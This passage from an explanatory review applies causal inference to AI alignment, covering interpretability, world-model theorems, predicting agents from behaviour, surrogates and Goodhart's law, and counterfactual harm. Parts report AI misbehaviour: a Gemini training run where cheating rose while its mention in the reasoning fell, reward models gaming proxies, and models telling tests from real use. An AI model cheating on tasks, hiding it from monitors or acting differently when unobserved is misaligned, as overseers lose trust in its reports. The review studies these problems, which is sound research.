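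Dictionaries of equal size agreed on 94% of their features. This counts against Lin and Liu's inference that the features are "arbitrary up to rotation", since arbitrary rotations would probably not agree so closely. The features are fairly stable at a given size, but the data don't determine which size is right. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

Joshi and colleagues recommend a more ambitious solution from causal representation learning. Researchers in this field usually assume that unknown variables generate the data, and look for conditions under which a method is guaranteed to recover those variables, apart from their order and scale. Typically, one condition is that the data include cases in which the variables change separately.

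In 2025, Joshi and colleagues applied this idea to language models with "sparse shift autoencoders", which learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. The method can separate sentiment from topic if sentiment sometimes changes without topic, but not if they always change together, however many pairs the researchers collect. The theory identifies which data would help, but researchers would still need to intervene on a recovered feature to show that the model uses it.

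### Does access to the network solve the problem?

Interpretability researchers can answer part of this criticism. They set activations directly, so they avoid the unmeasured confounding that affects observational studies, and they can compute how a change affects the model's output on the tested prompts.

This reply does not address how to interpret the effect. The 46.7% loss of preference in GPT-2 was real, and no hidden variable produced it, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model normally uses that direction.

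The choice of prompts can also reintroduce confounding. If the honest answers in a test set are also more formal, researchers may mistake a feature that responds to formality for one that responds to honesty, even with full access to the activations. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the feature on several sets of prompts, including some in which honesty and formality aren't correlated.

Interpretability researchers found many of these faults themselves. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, co-wrote both the paper on illusory patches and the one on autoencoders. Makelov and Lange did their work in a training programme for alignment researchers, and Bussmann and Leask later began theirs in the same programme. Geiger and colleagues, whose theory of causal abstraction Sutter's team tested, had warned against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's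 internal workings. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this record and describe their contribution as a common framework for known problems.

Lin and Liu argue that the field treats each failure as a separate hazard instead of asking researchers to state their assumptions in advance. Their second audit offers slight evidence that self-criticism helps. The coders found a validation score used in place of an argument in only two of seven abstracts on activation patching, where illusions are well known, but in all six on sparse autoencoders. The samples are small and include only abstracts.

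### Can an explanation be useful without being unique?

Some researchers no longer aim to explain fully how a network works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that its team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which it could measure progress with proxy tasks. These are tests on today's models that stand in for larger safety goals. Google DeepMind advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

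In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being tested, where adding a simple direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. On this pragmatic view, it may not matter that a network has thousands of valid explanations, as long as the one researchers use helps them predict or control what the model does. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state their goal.

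A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post worried that the approach would exclude the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

Joshi and colleagues object that a proxy task is informative only if success on it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed. A probe that detects deception through a quirk of the test prompts would look as useful in testing as one that detects deception itself, and the difference would appear only in deployment.

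A pragmatic researcher could test the probe on more varied data. Joshi and colleagues agree that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, but think causal theory could also identify which changes in the data are likely to break a method. They have used the theory to explain several known failures, but have not yet shown that it can predict new ones.

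## Can causal theory predict how AI systems act in new situations?

In 2018, Judea Pearl used causal theory to predict broad limits on AI. He argued that machine learning systems learned only associations, and that no amount of passively collected data would let them infer the effects of new actions. He also expected them to perform badly when conditions changed, because any of several mechanisms can cause a correlation to shift, and a system that has learned only correlations cannot identify which one did.

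*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) applies the argument to language models. Training adjusts a model to make the next word of its training text more probable. If two causal explanations imply the same probabilities for the data, they lead to identical adjustments, so training does not favor the true one. This is the case for the two coin-toss models of a medical treatment, which produce the same patient records.

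### Causal confusion

Some alignment researchers on LessWrong feared that larger models would still be "causally confused". In their example, people in shorts buy more ice cream, but only because both depend on the sun. Suppose that 80% of people in shorts buy ice cream in a sunny town and 20% in a cloudy one. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, with nothing to show which town the data came from, will predict 50% and be wrong in both. More data of the same kind will not help. A confused system might predict badly in a new place, or it might competently do something useless, such as handing out shorts to sell ice cream. The researchers saw this as a reason to doubt that scaling up passive training would be enough to produce general AI.

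Commenters replied that a large network could infer the missing variable from other clues, which is true if the text contains any. One pointed out that people learn most of their science from books, not from their own experiments. That reply is stronger because text describes interventions. A language model that reads a report of a trial in which doctors treated everyone has evidence that distinguishes the two coin-toss models, even though it did not intervene itself.

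AI agents can also intervene for themselves. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* includes a proof that when an agent sets X by its own action, the results it sees come from P(Y | do(X)), provided no hidden influence affects both the agent's choice and Y.

Pearl partly retreated after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), his co-author on *The Book of Why*, he accepted that a model can pick up causal information from books. According to the LessWrong post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, his position was already puzzling because he said that statistics cannot replace a causal model, yet showed how to build one out of ordinary statistical parts. The two claims are compatible, because a network may be able to represent the right causal model and still lack the data to choose it over a wrong one.

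Pearl has kept the rest of his argument. In *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, a summary of a later conversation, he calls the output of language models a "salad of rumors" and says that learning from causal models in human writing is different from learning causes from data. New Savanna's *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) relays his example of hospitals. Language models never receive the hospitals' raw data, only what doctors wrote about it, and those doctors already had ideas about how diseases work. The philosophers Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that structural causal models keep their theoretical value.

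### Causal reasoning in 2026

Pearl's distinction suggests testing models on systems that nobody has written about. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates failing production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, each with about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so a model cannot rely on what it has read. The model may run 15 experiments before it recommends a repair and explains the cause.

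GPT-6 Astra did best of the 12 models, giving an acceptable repair and explanation in 43% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. No model reliably repaired systems with two independent causes. The strongest models often tested the right controls but missed the setting or combination that worked. When they did try a working repair, they nearly always recommended it.

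The same models can do much better when they are told which effect or probability to find. In a separate test that specified this, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 questions correctly and Opus 5.5 answered 98%. GPT-6 Astra got only 62%, so a model's skill at answering causal questions doesn't always match its skill at finding the right experiment. Astra's 43% on the repairs still counts against the strongest reading of Pearl's claim, since a system that could only match correlations would rarely succeed there. It doesn't contradict the mathematics behind the claim, because these agents were running experiments.

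Other results vary widely by test. GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% on one part of *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data-science agents. On the open-ended "what if" questions of *The Illusion of What If* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 led with a score of 64.62. On one set of automatically generated counterfactual questions in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every GPT model scored about 50%, which is chance, while a random forest (a simple statistical classifier) scored 79%. The questions probably contained clues to the answers that had little to do with causal reasoning, so neither score is strong evidence about it.

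### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) reasoned from an agent's performance instead of from data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

In their set-up, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. A change is an intervention on the environment, or a lottery between several interventions, and the agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If δ is zero for every such change, in almost all environments the agent's decision rules determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences utility. If δ is small, the model recovered from the decision rules has errors that grow in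 proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and scores 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, so it takes the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An observer wants to know whether seeding clouds causes rain. The observer sets up a lottery: with probability q a plane seeds the clouds, and otherwise a machine keeps the day dry. If seeded clouds bring rain 80% of the time, the chance of rain is 0.8q, and the agent starts taking the umbrella when q passes 62.5%. The observer can work backwards from that switching point:

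0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

Next, the observer orders the plane to stay on the ground instead of seeding. If the agent now switches at 83.3%, the chance of rain without seeding must be 0.5 / 0.833, or 60%. The observer can therefore tell from the agent's umbrella choices alone that seeding raises the chance of rain by 20 percentage points.

This theorem fits with Pearl's argument. If the training data do not determine the causal model, no training method can produce an agent that copes with every change, because the model could be worked out from that agent's choices. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier whose labels cause the features it sees. Data from one environment generally do not show the direction of causation, so the classifier has to solve a causal discovery problem before it can adapt reliably. They cite the Causal Hierarchy Theorem as a closely related result.

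The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it never observes, and the observer must know the agent's utility function. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the parts of the environment that determine utility, so it applies to classification but not to most reinforcement learning. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do have such effects.

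### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences.

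Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

An agent that handles goals of 101 steps but succeeds half as often as the best possible agent has δ = 0.5. For a transition that happens half the time, its model's estimate of the probability is off by at most 10 percentage points. So an agent that can pursue long goals must contain an accurate model, even if the agent is fairly unreliable.

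The observer gets the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot that will push a stiff door 100 times could have to commit at the start to either getting it to open more than 60 times or getting it to open 60 times or fewer. A competent robot will pick the likelier option, and varying the threshold reveals how often it expects the door to open. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without having learned anything about the transition probabilities.

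They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that agents can only partly observe.

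An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose two variables, X and Y, always change in the same time step. An agent that knows how each action changes the pair can pursue any goal without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If someone intervened on X alone, the agent would need to know which variable causes the other.

Neither theorem establishes that a particular chatbot has a world model. That would require evidence that the chatbot performs well over the required range of changes or goals, and the repair results suggest that today's best agents do not in unfamiliar systems. "Learned" here means only that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The theorems don't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or how its network stores the information.

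Richens and colleagues hope that developers will extract such models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety. Asking the agent is a less reliable way to obtain them. Friedl and colleagues, who took their definition of an agent from the 2024 paper, proved that their limit on training for honesty applies even to agents that adapt perfectly to every change.

### Marking what has changed

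A developer who has tested a system in one setting and wants to use it in another faces a problem that Pearl and Elias Bareinboim called transportability. They published a formal approach to it in 2011 and proved completeness results the following year. An analyst draws the causal graph and marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. The graph then shows which findings carry over and what new data the analyst needs for the rest.

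Take the invented safety-prompt example again, with user type L, prompt A and harmful chat Y. Suppose the company tested the prompt on a population that was half risky users, but only 10% of users in a new market are risky. The marker points to L. The effect of the prompt within each group is unchanged, so the company can reweight its results:

P*(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | do(A), L = l) × P*(L = l),

where the star denotes the new market. With the prompt on, the rate of harm would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. With it off, the rate would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%. The prompt would prevent 2.8 harmful chats in every hundred, compared with six in the original population.

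If the markets differ only in operators' habits, the marker points to A, and the company can ignore it because do(A) overrides those habits. But if users in the new market have learned ways around the prompt, the marker points to Y. The old results are then not enough to determine the rate of harm in the new market, and the company needs outcome data from there or further assumptions.

Causality researchers have taken this much further. Bareinboim's speaker biography for a 2026 talk, *Towards Causal Artificial Intelligence*, credits him with the first general solution to combining data from different kinds of study. Richens and Everitt used the same kind of marker, called a "regime node", and cited this literature. They explained that it did not already contain their theorem because transportability theory assumes that all prior knowledge takes the form of a causal graph, while a neural network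 might have found some other way to generalise.

### The same behaviour from different models

Transportability concerns what an analyst can predict about the world. To predict an AI system's decisions, the analyst also needs to know how the system expects the world to respond. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer about these expectations from watching the system in one environment.

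They assume the AI acts as if guided by a structural causal model and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it was trained. The observer sees the situations, decisions and utilities in that environment, but not the AI's model.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It aims to make as many patients well as possible. Blood pressure, Z, also affects the disease. The AI is then used on patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Five equally common types of patient account for everything the AI saw in training, and two different causal models fit those data perfectly:

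| Patient type | Z in training | In training: A, B | Model 1 with Z fixed at 1: A, B | Model 2 with Z fixed at 1: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ill, well | Ill, well | Ill, well |
| 2 | 0 | Ill, well | Ill, ill | Well, ill |
| 3 | 0 | Well, ill | Ill, well | Well, ill |
| 4 | 1 | Well, well | Well, well | Well, well |
| 5 | 0 | Ill, ill | Ill, well | Well, ill |
| Share who are well | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

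An AI with either model would choose B throughout training. With the second drug, an AI with Model 1 would still choose B, but one with Model 2 would switch to A. The observer could not have predicted this switch from the AI's earlier behaviour.

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because those patients already had Z = 1 in training. Their predictions can differ for the other 60%, who were never observed with Z = 1. Among all patients, 40% had Z = 1 and got well on B, and 20% had Z = 1 and got well on A, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points. The other 60% could all get well only on A, or all only on B, so the AI might expect B to do anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better.

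The general rule, for a yes-or-no outcome and an AI with no other information about the patient, is that an observer can rule out decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P(Z = z, Y = 1 | do(d)) − P(Z = z, Y = 1 | do(d*)) > 1 − P(Z = z | do(d*)),

where z is the value that the change imposes. The lead that d already has in cases with that value must be larger than the share of cases without it. If 90% of the patients had already had Z = 1, a lead of 20 points would have been enough to rule out treatment A. The rule is exact: when no alternative satisfies it, there is always a model that fits the data and makes d* at least as good a choice.

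Observing the AI in several environments or knowing part of the causal graph narrows the range. Weaker assumptions widen it. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the range in the medical example grows to between −55 and +88 points. If the AI knows that some mechanism has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

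We can infer even less from an AI's behaviour about whether it considers its decisions fair. Under Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual definition of fairness, any record of behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that it treats people fairly. Its beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to bound from behaviour.

These limits come directly from causal inference. Bellot and colleagues build on bounds that James Robins, the economist Charles Manski and Pearl developed for studies with incomplete information. Bellot had also written about transportability with Bareinboim. The new step is to apply the bounds to a model the AI is assumed to have, rather than to the world, as earlier researchers did.

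### What this means for safety tests

A developer usually tests a system in conditions that differ somewhat from deployment. If the developer ran a safety test using patients like those in training, the two systems in the medical example would get identical scores. Adding more patients of the same kind would make the scores more precise but no more informative about the second drug. The developer would learn much more from a few patients taking that drug.

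The rule also shows why it matters whether an AI can distinguish a test from real use. Let z be "this is real use". If that value never occurs in testing, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1, the left-hand side is 0, and the observer cannot rule anything out. Bellot and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their formula applies to it. To rule anything out, a developer needs evidence about the system's internal model or a reason to believe that the system treats testing and real use alike.

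The bounds cover the worst case, allowing for every causal model that fits the data, however contrived, without considering which ones training is likely to produce. A system that behaved well in a thousand varied tests may well continue to do so, because simple models that generalise smoothly could be much more common than ones like Model 2. But that is a claim about how neural networks learn, and it would need separate evidence.

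### Evidence from language models

Researchers have so far cited these theorems more often than they have tested them on language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to build a language model that simulates environments such as websites and operating systems. Bellot and colleagues' bounds are harder to apply because an analyst would need a list of the relevant variables, a measure of the model's objective, and data on the effects of every decision the model could make.

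Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closest to testing one of the underlying assumptions, that a system acts as if it has stable beliefs. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

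For the most capable models, this one number explained roughly 60–90% of the variation in the held-out answers, but it worked much less well for weaker models. Predictions for the strongest models also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted their method on two areas and applied it to the third. But Smolin and Wilder still inferred the belief for each new case from the model's answers about that case. Bellot and colleagues' observer has the harder task of predicting a decision after a change using only behaviour from before it.

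*Propensity Inference* (2026) tries to predict when language models will take unauthorised actions, based on features of the situation such as how effective the action would be. It describes theoretical arguments about goal-directed behaviour as "notoriously difficult to apply" to what language models observably do. The project did not produce an explicit account of what the language models believed about their situation or the consequences of their actions. Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI has a model of both.

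## Which causal tools does alignment still use little?

Besides the bounds that Bellot and colleagues borrowed, causal inference has tools for more everyday questions, such as whether a test score is a good proxy for safety or how far to trust a pattern in chat logs. Alignment researchers already use the reasoning behind some of these tools, often under other names. Applications below without a named source are suggestions, not published proposals.

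### When can a proxy replace the real outcome?

A trial that measures whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, that changes sooner. In alignment, a reward model's score is used as a surrogate for people's considered judgement.

A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still mislead about a treatment's effect on it. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then took patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to treatment and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

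In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for trusting a surrogate S in place of a true outcome T when testing a treatment Z. The treatment must affect S, S must predict T, and once we know S, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about T:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The heart drugs must have failed the last condition, because otherwise calmer heartbeats would have meant fewer deaths. This condition is hard to check even in a randomised trial. Patients who reach the same heartbeat with and without a drug may differ in other ways, so comparing them is no longer a randomised comparison.

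The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later described three ways a treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when a better surrogate usually goes with a better outcome. Each has a plausible counterpart in chatbot training. First, training might raise the reward score and separately make the model better at hiding mistakes. Second, the score and the quality of an answer might share a common cause without the score reflecting quality itself. Third, training might raise scores in casual chats, while the score tracks safety only in medical ones.

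Alignment researchers usually discuss these failures as cases of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated several ways this can happen. Garrabrant is the MIRI researcher who later proposed finite factored sets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises their four variants:

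| Variant | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, so choosing the highest scores also selects for the difference |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at extreme values |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal correlate, but changing the proxy does not change the goal |
| Adversarial | Someone deliberately games the proxy |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the causal variant of Goodhart's law to reward models that learn to score length instead of quality. In the paper's experiments, which tracked a "gold" score as training raised the proxy score, this was expected to look much like regressional Goodhart. A developer therefore can't tell the two apart from the scores alone. To do so, the developer would have to change the length of answers while holding the rest fixed, as Reber and colleagues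 tried to do with double rewrites.

How bad the problem gets also depends on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and the goal and the error follow the same bell curve, centred on 0. An option that scores 10 on the proxy is then worth 5 on average, so pushing the proxy higher still helps. If huge errors are instead much more common than huge successes, an extreme score is nearly always due to error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tails of the error distribution determine whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the true goal or actively harmful.

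Their analysis starts from the gap between measure and goal, regardless of what caused it. A later workshop paper, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's *On the strength of goodhart's law*, calls causality a central question in formalising the law. The forum post *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* goes further and treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. An agent can be wrong about which arrows exist, what function a variable follows, or how the random factors behave. These mistakes correspond to the parts of a structural causal model, so a developer can use them as a checklist. None of this work provides the condition Prentice wanted for relying on a particular proxy in a particular trial.

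### A proxy that improved while behaviour got worse

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google's own training, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with cheating appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

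If those signs track actual cheating, for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

Blood pressure is a useful surrogate for strokes because it lies on the path from the drug to the outcome. An admission of cheating is a consequence of cheating, so suppressing the admission doesn't treat the cheating itself. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in such talk. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the extra cheating.

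Medical researchers now often judge a surrogate across many trials. They plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome, and trust the surrogate for a new treatment if the two effects have been closely correlated. Alignment researchers could do the same with training methods, by measuring how each of perhaps twenty changes to training affects the reward score and a slower, more reliable outcome, such as a careful expert review. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* comes close to this for methods that optimise the reward score directly.

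The choice of methods would matter, because a score that proved reliable across changes to the training data could fail as soon as developers optimised it. AI developers do train models against their own measurements, whereas nobody designs a blood pressure drug by rewarding whatever changes the reading on the cuff. The approach also needs cases in which someone has observed the true outcome, so no set of trials could validate a surrogate for a disaster that has never happened.

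### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. This is useful because analysts can rarely show that no such confounder exists. In the 1950s, some sceptics argued that a hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

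Peng Ding and VanderWeele later gave a sharper limit. Suppose a hidden trait is a times as common with the treatment as without it, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by b. If the treatment does nothing, the trait can produce a risk ratio of at most

ab / (a + b − 1).

Setting a equal to b and solving for an observed risk ratio RR gives the E-value,

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A hidden confounder could explain the whole result if it had a 3.41-fold association with both the treatment and the outcome, but not if both associations were weaker than that.

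In the invented safety-prompt logs, harm was 1.78 times as common with the prompt on, which gives an E-value of 2.96. The prompt reduced harm, but confounding by user type made it appear to increase harm. Risky users were four times as common among chats with the prompt, and their risk of harm was 7.5 to 10 times that of ordinary users. A confounder that strong can inflate a risk ratio about threefold. An analyst without records of user type might find the E-value reassuring and wrongly conclude that the prompt causes harm.

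After adjustment for user type, the prompt lowered the risk of harm from 17% to 11%. The E-value for a protective effect uses the inverted risk ratio, here 17/11, which gives 2.46. To explain away the benefit, a hidden factor would have to make harm more likely and be more common where the prompt was off. The E-value does not show whether a bias runs in that direction. If operators reacted to unrecorded warnings by switching the prompt on for users who were about to cause harm, the prompt would be more effective than the estimate suggests.

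Preference data invite the same treatment. Take the comparisons in which Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time. Suppose structure has no effect on anyone. If the structured answer was also the better one in 78% of those pairs, and people picked the better answer 78% of the time, they would still choose the structured one about 65.5% of the time:

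0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.66.

That seems plausible, so the raw figure is weak evidence that people like structure for its own sake. A few dozen careful quality ratings would show how close the real data come to 78%.

John Ioannidis and others have criticised how researchers use E-values. An E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it doesn't indicate which confounders are likely, and reporting it without a comparison may falsely reassure readers. The E-value also ignores errors in measuring the outcome, such as when an automatic judge overlooks subtle harm.

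In interpretability, Lin and Liu want each paper to test at least one assumption and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They supply text that can be adapted for methods sections. In their hand-picked sample of ten papers, three had a partial sensitivity analysis and seven had none. The E-value is the wrong tool for most interpretability papers, because researchers set a network's activations themselves. Researchers would do better to estimate how much of a patch's effect could have come through a route that the network normally leaves unused.

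### Outcomes that should not change

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that would show the same bias as the main outcome. If the treatment seems to affect it, the comparison is flawed. Lisa Jackson and colleagues used this idea in 2006 to examine studies of flu vaccines in older people. During the flu season, vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people. Before the season began, when the vaccine could hardly have prevented any flu deaths, their risk was 61% lower. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated.

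The chatbot company could look at each user's first message. Users write it before seeing any reply, so the prompt can't change it if they can't see the prompt. If, among risky users, 40% of those with the prompt on opened with a forbidden request, compared with 30% of those with it off, operators must have chosen whether to turn it on based on something the logs omit, and adjusting for user type would not be enough. The check would not work if users knew which products ran the prompt and went elsewhere to make such requests.

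A treatment can also serve as a negative control. The opening vowel in Reber and colleagues' film reviews was in effect a negative control, because it should not have changed the reward. Interpretability researchers make a similar check when they apply a method to a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did.

A developer who has trained a model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions could also give it history questions of the same length and difficulty. If the new model scores lower on both, it may have become worse at following the test's format, or the grader may have changed. The developer would need to choose the history questions carefully, because safety training can make a model more cautious in general, and a lower history score would then be a real side effect of the training rather than a sign of bias.

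A clean result is weaker evidence than a failed one, because the confounder that distorts the main outcome may be only weakly related to the control. With suitable pairs of negative controls, researchers can sometimes correct for a hidden confounder as well as detect it, but they need further assumptions about how the controls relate to it.

### How many people did a treatment harm?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a trial cannot distinguish the two by survival rate. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

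A trial that finds 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it fits both cases, and also a worse one:

| | First treatment | Second treatment | Most harmful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Survive only if treated | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Survive only if untreated | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Die either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The third row is the harm, which cannot exceed 20% because only 20% of treated patients die. More information can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides patients into two equal groups. In one, 90% survive without treatment and everyone survives with it, so treatment harms nobody. In the other, 10% survive without treatment and 60% survive with it, so it can harm at most 10% of that group. The overall survival rates are still 50% and 80%, but treatment can now harm at most 5% of all patients.

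Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If U is the person's actual utility and U* is what they would have had under the default, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, U* − U),

and the benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the agent's objective, which makes harm count 1 + λ times as much as benefit.

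They compare this with ordinary caution about risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a mean return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her position by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the position by 20. If the designers subtract a penalty for variance, the assistant shrinks the position as the penalty grows and eventually cancels the investment, but it never chooses the trade that adds $10.

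An assistant that is averse enough to harm does choose the trade. Compared with leaving Alice's investment alone, the 20-fold position has an expected benefit of about $2,058 and an expected harm of about $158, while the trade has a benefit of $10 and no harm. But the assistant prefers the trade only once λ reaches about 12, which means counting harm about 13 times as much as benefit. Designers would find it hard to justify any exact value of λ.

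Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of drug doses learned from trial data, and found doses that were much less harmful than the standard choice and just as effective. This result depends on the model as well as the trial data, which alone would usually give only a range for the harm. They also proved that algorithms without counterfactual reasoning are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. Richens wrote the paper at DeepMind and later worked with Everitt on what agents must know about causes, so this tool already has some connection to alignment research.

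Developers could report such ranges when they replace one chatbot with another. Suppose an update cuts the share of conversations that end badly from 5% to 3%. The update may have harmed nobody, or all of the remaining 3% might have ended well with the old version. Developers can run both versions on the same opening messages to see which replies got worse. This would narrow the range but not eliminate it, because they can't observe how the same user would have reacted to the old reply.

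### Does harm need counterfactuals?

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which is the most widely accepted definition in philosophy but has well-known counterexamples. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and a second agent would have deleted them a minute later. The customer would have been no better off if the first agent had not acted, so by a simple comparison the first agent did no harm. Richens and colleagues argue that such cases are also problems for theories of what causes a particular event, and that a formal causal analysis can resolve them. For complicated situations, they offer a definition of harm based on particular causal paths.

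*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) puts the default in a different place, adding a default utility and a utility for each outcome to a causal model. It then connects harm to what caused the actual outcome. On this kind of account, the first agent harmed the customer because it caused a loss that left them below the default utility, whatever the second agent was about to do. Both papers treat a causal model as necessary for defining harm, but they use it differently.

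A default also helps distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. An assistant that could have found Alice an extra $10 and didn't leaves her worse off than she could have been. Under either definition, whether this counts as harm depends on whether the assistant looks for such trades by default. The causal model doesn't determine the default, and a company could make its product look harmless by choosing a convenient one.

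Some statisticians reject individual counterfactuals as a basis for medical decisions. Philip Dawid, who had proposed a forerunner of causal influence diagrams, and Stephen Senn argued in 2023 that doctors can personalise treatment without such counterfactuals. A doctor can compare each treatment's survival rate among patients who are alike in every measurable way, and choose the treatment with the higher rate. Whether the disease or the drug causes the deaths doesn't change a patient's chance of survival.

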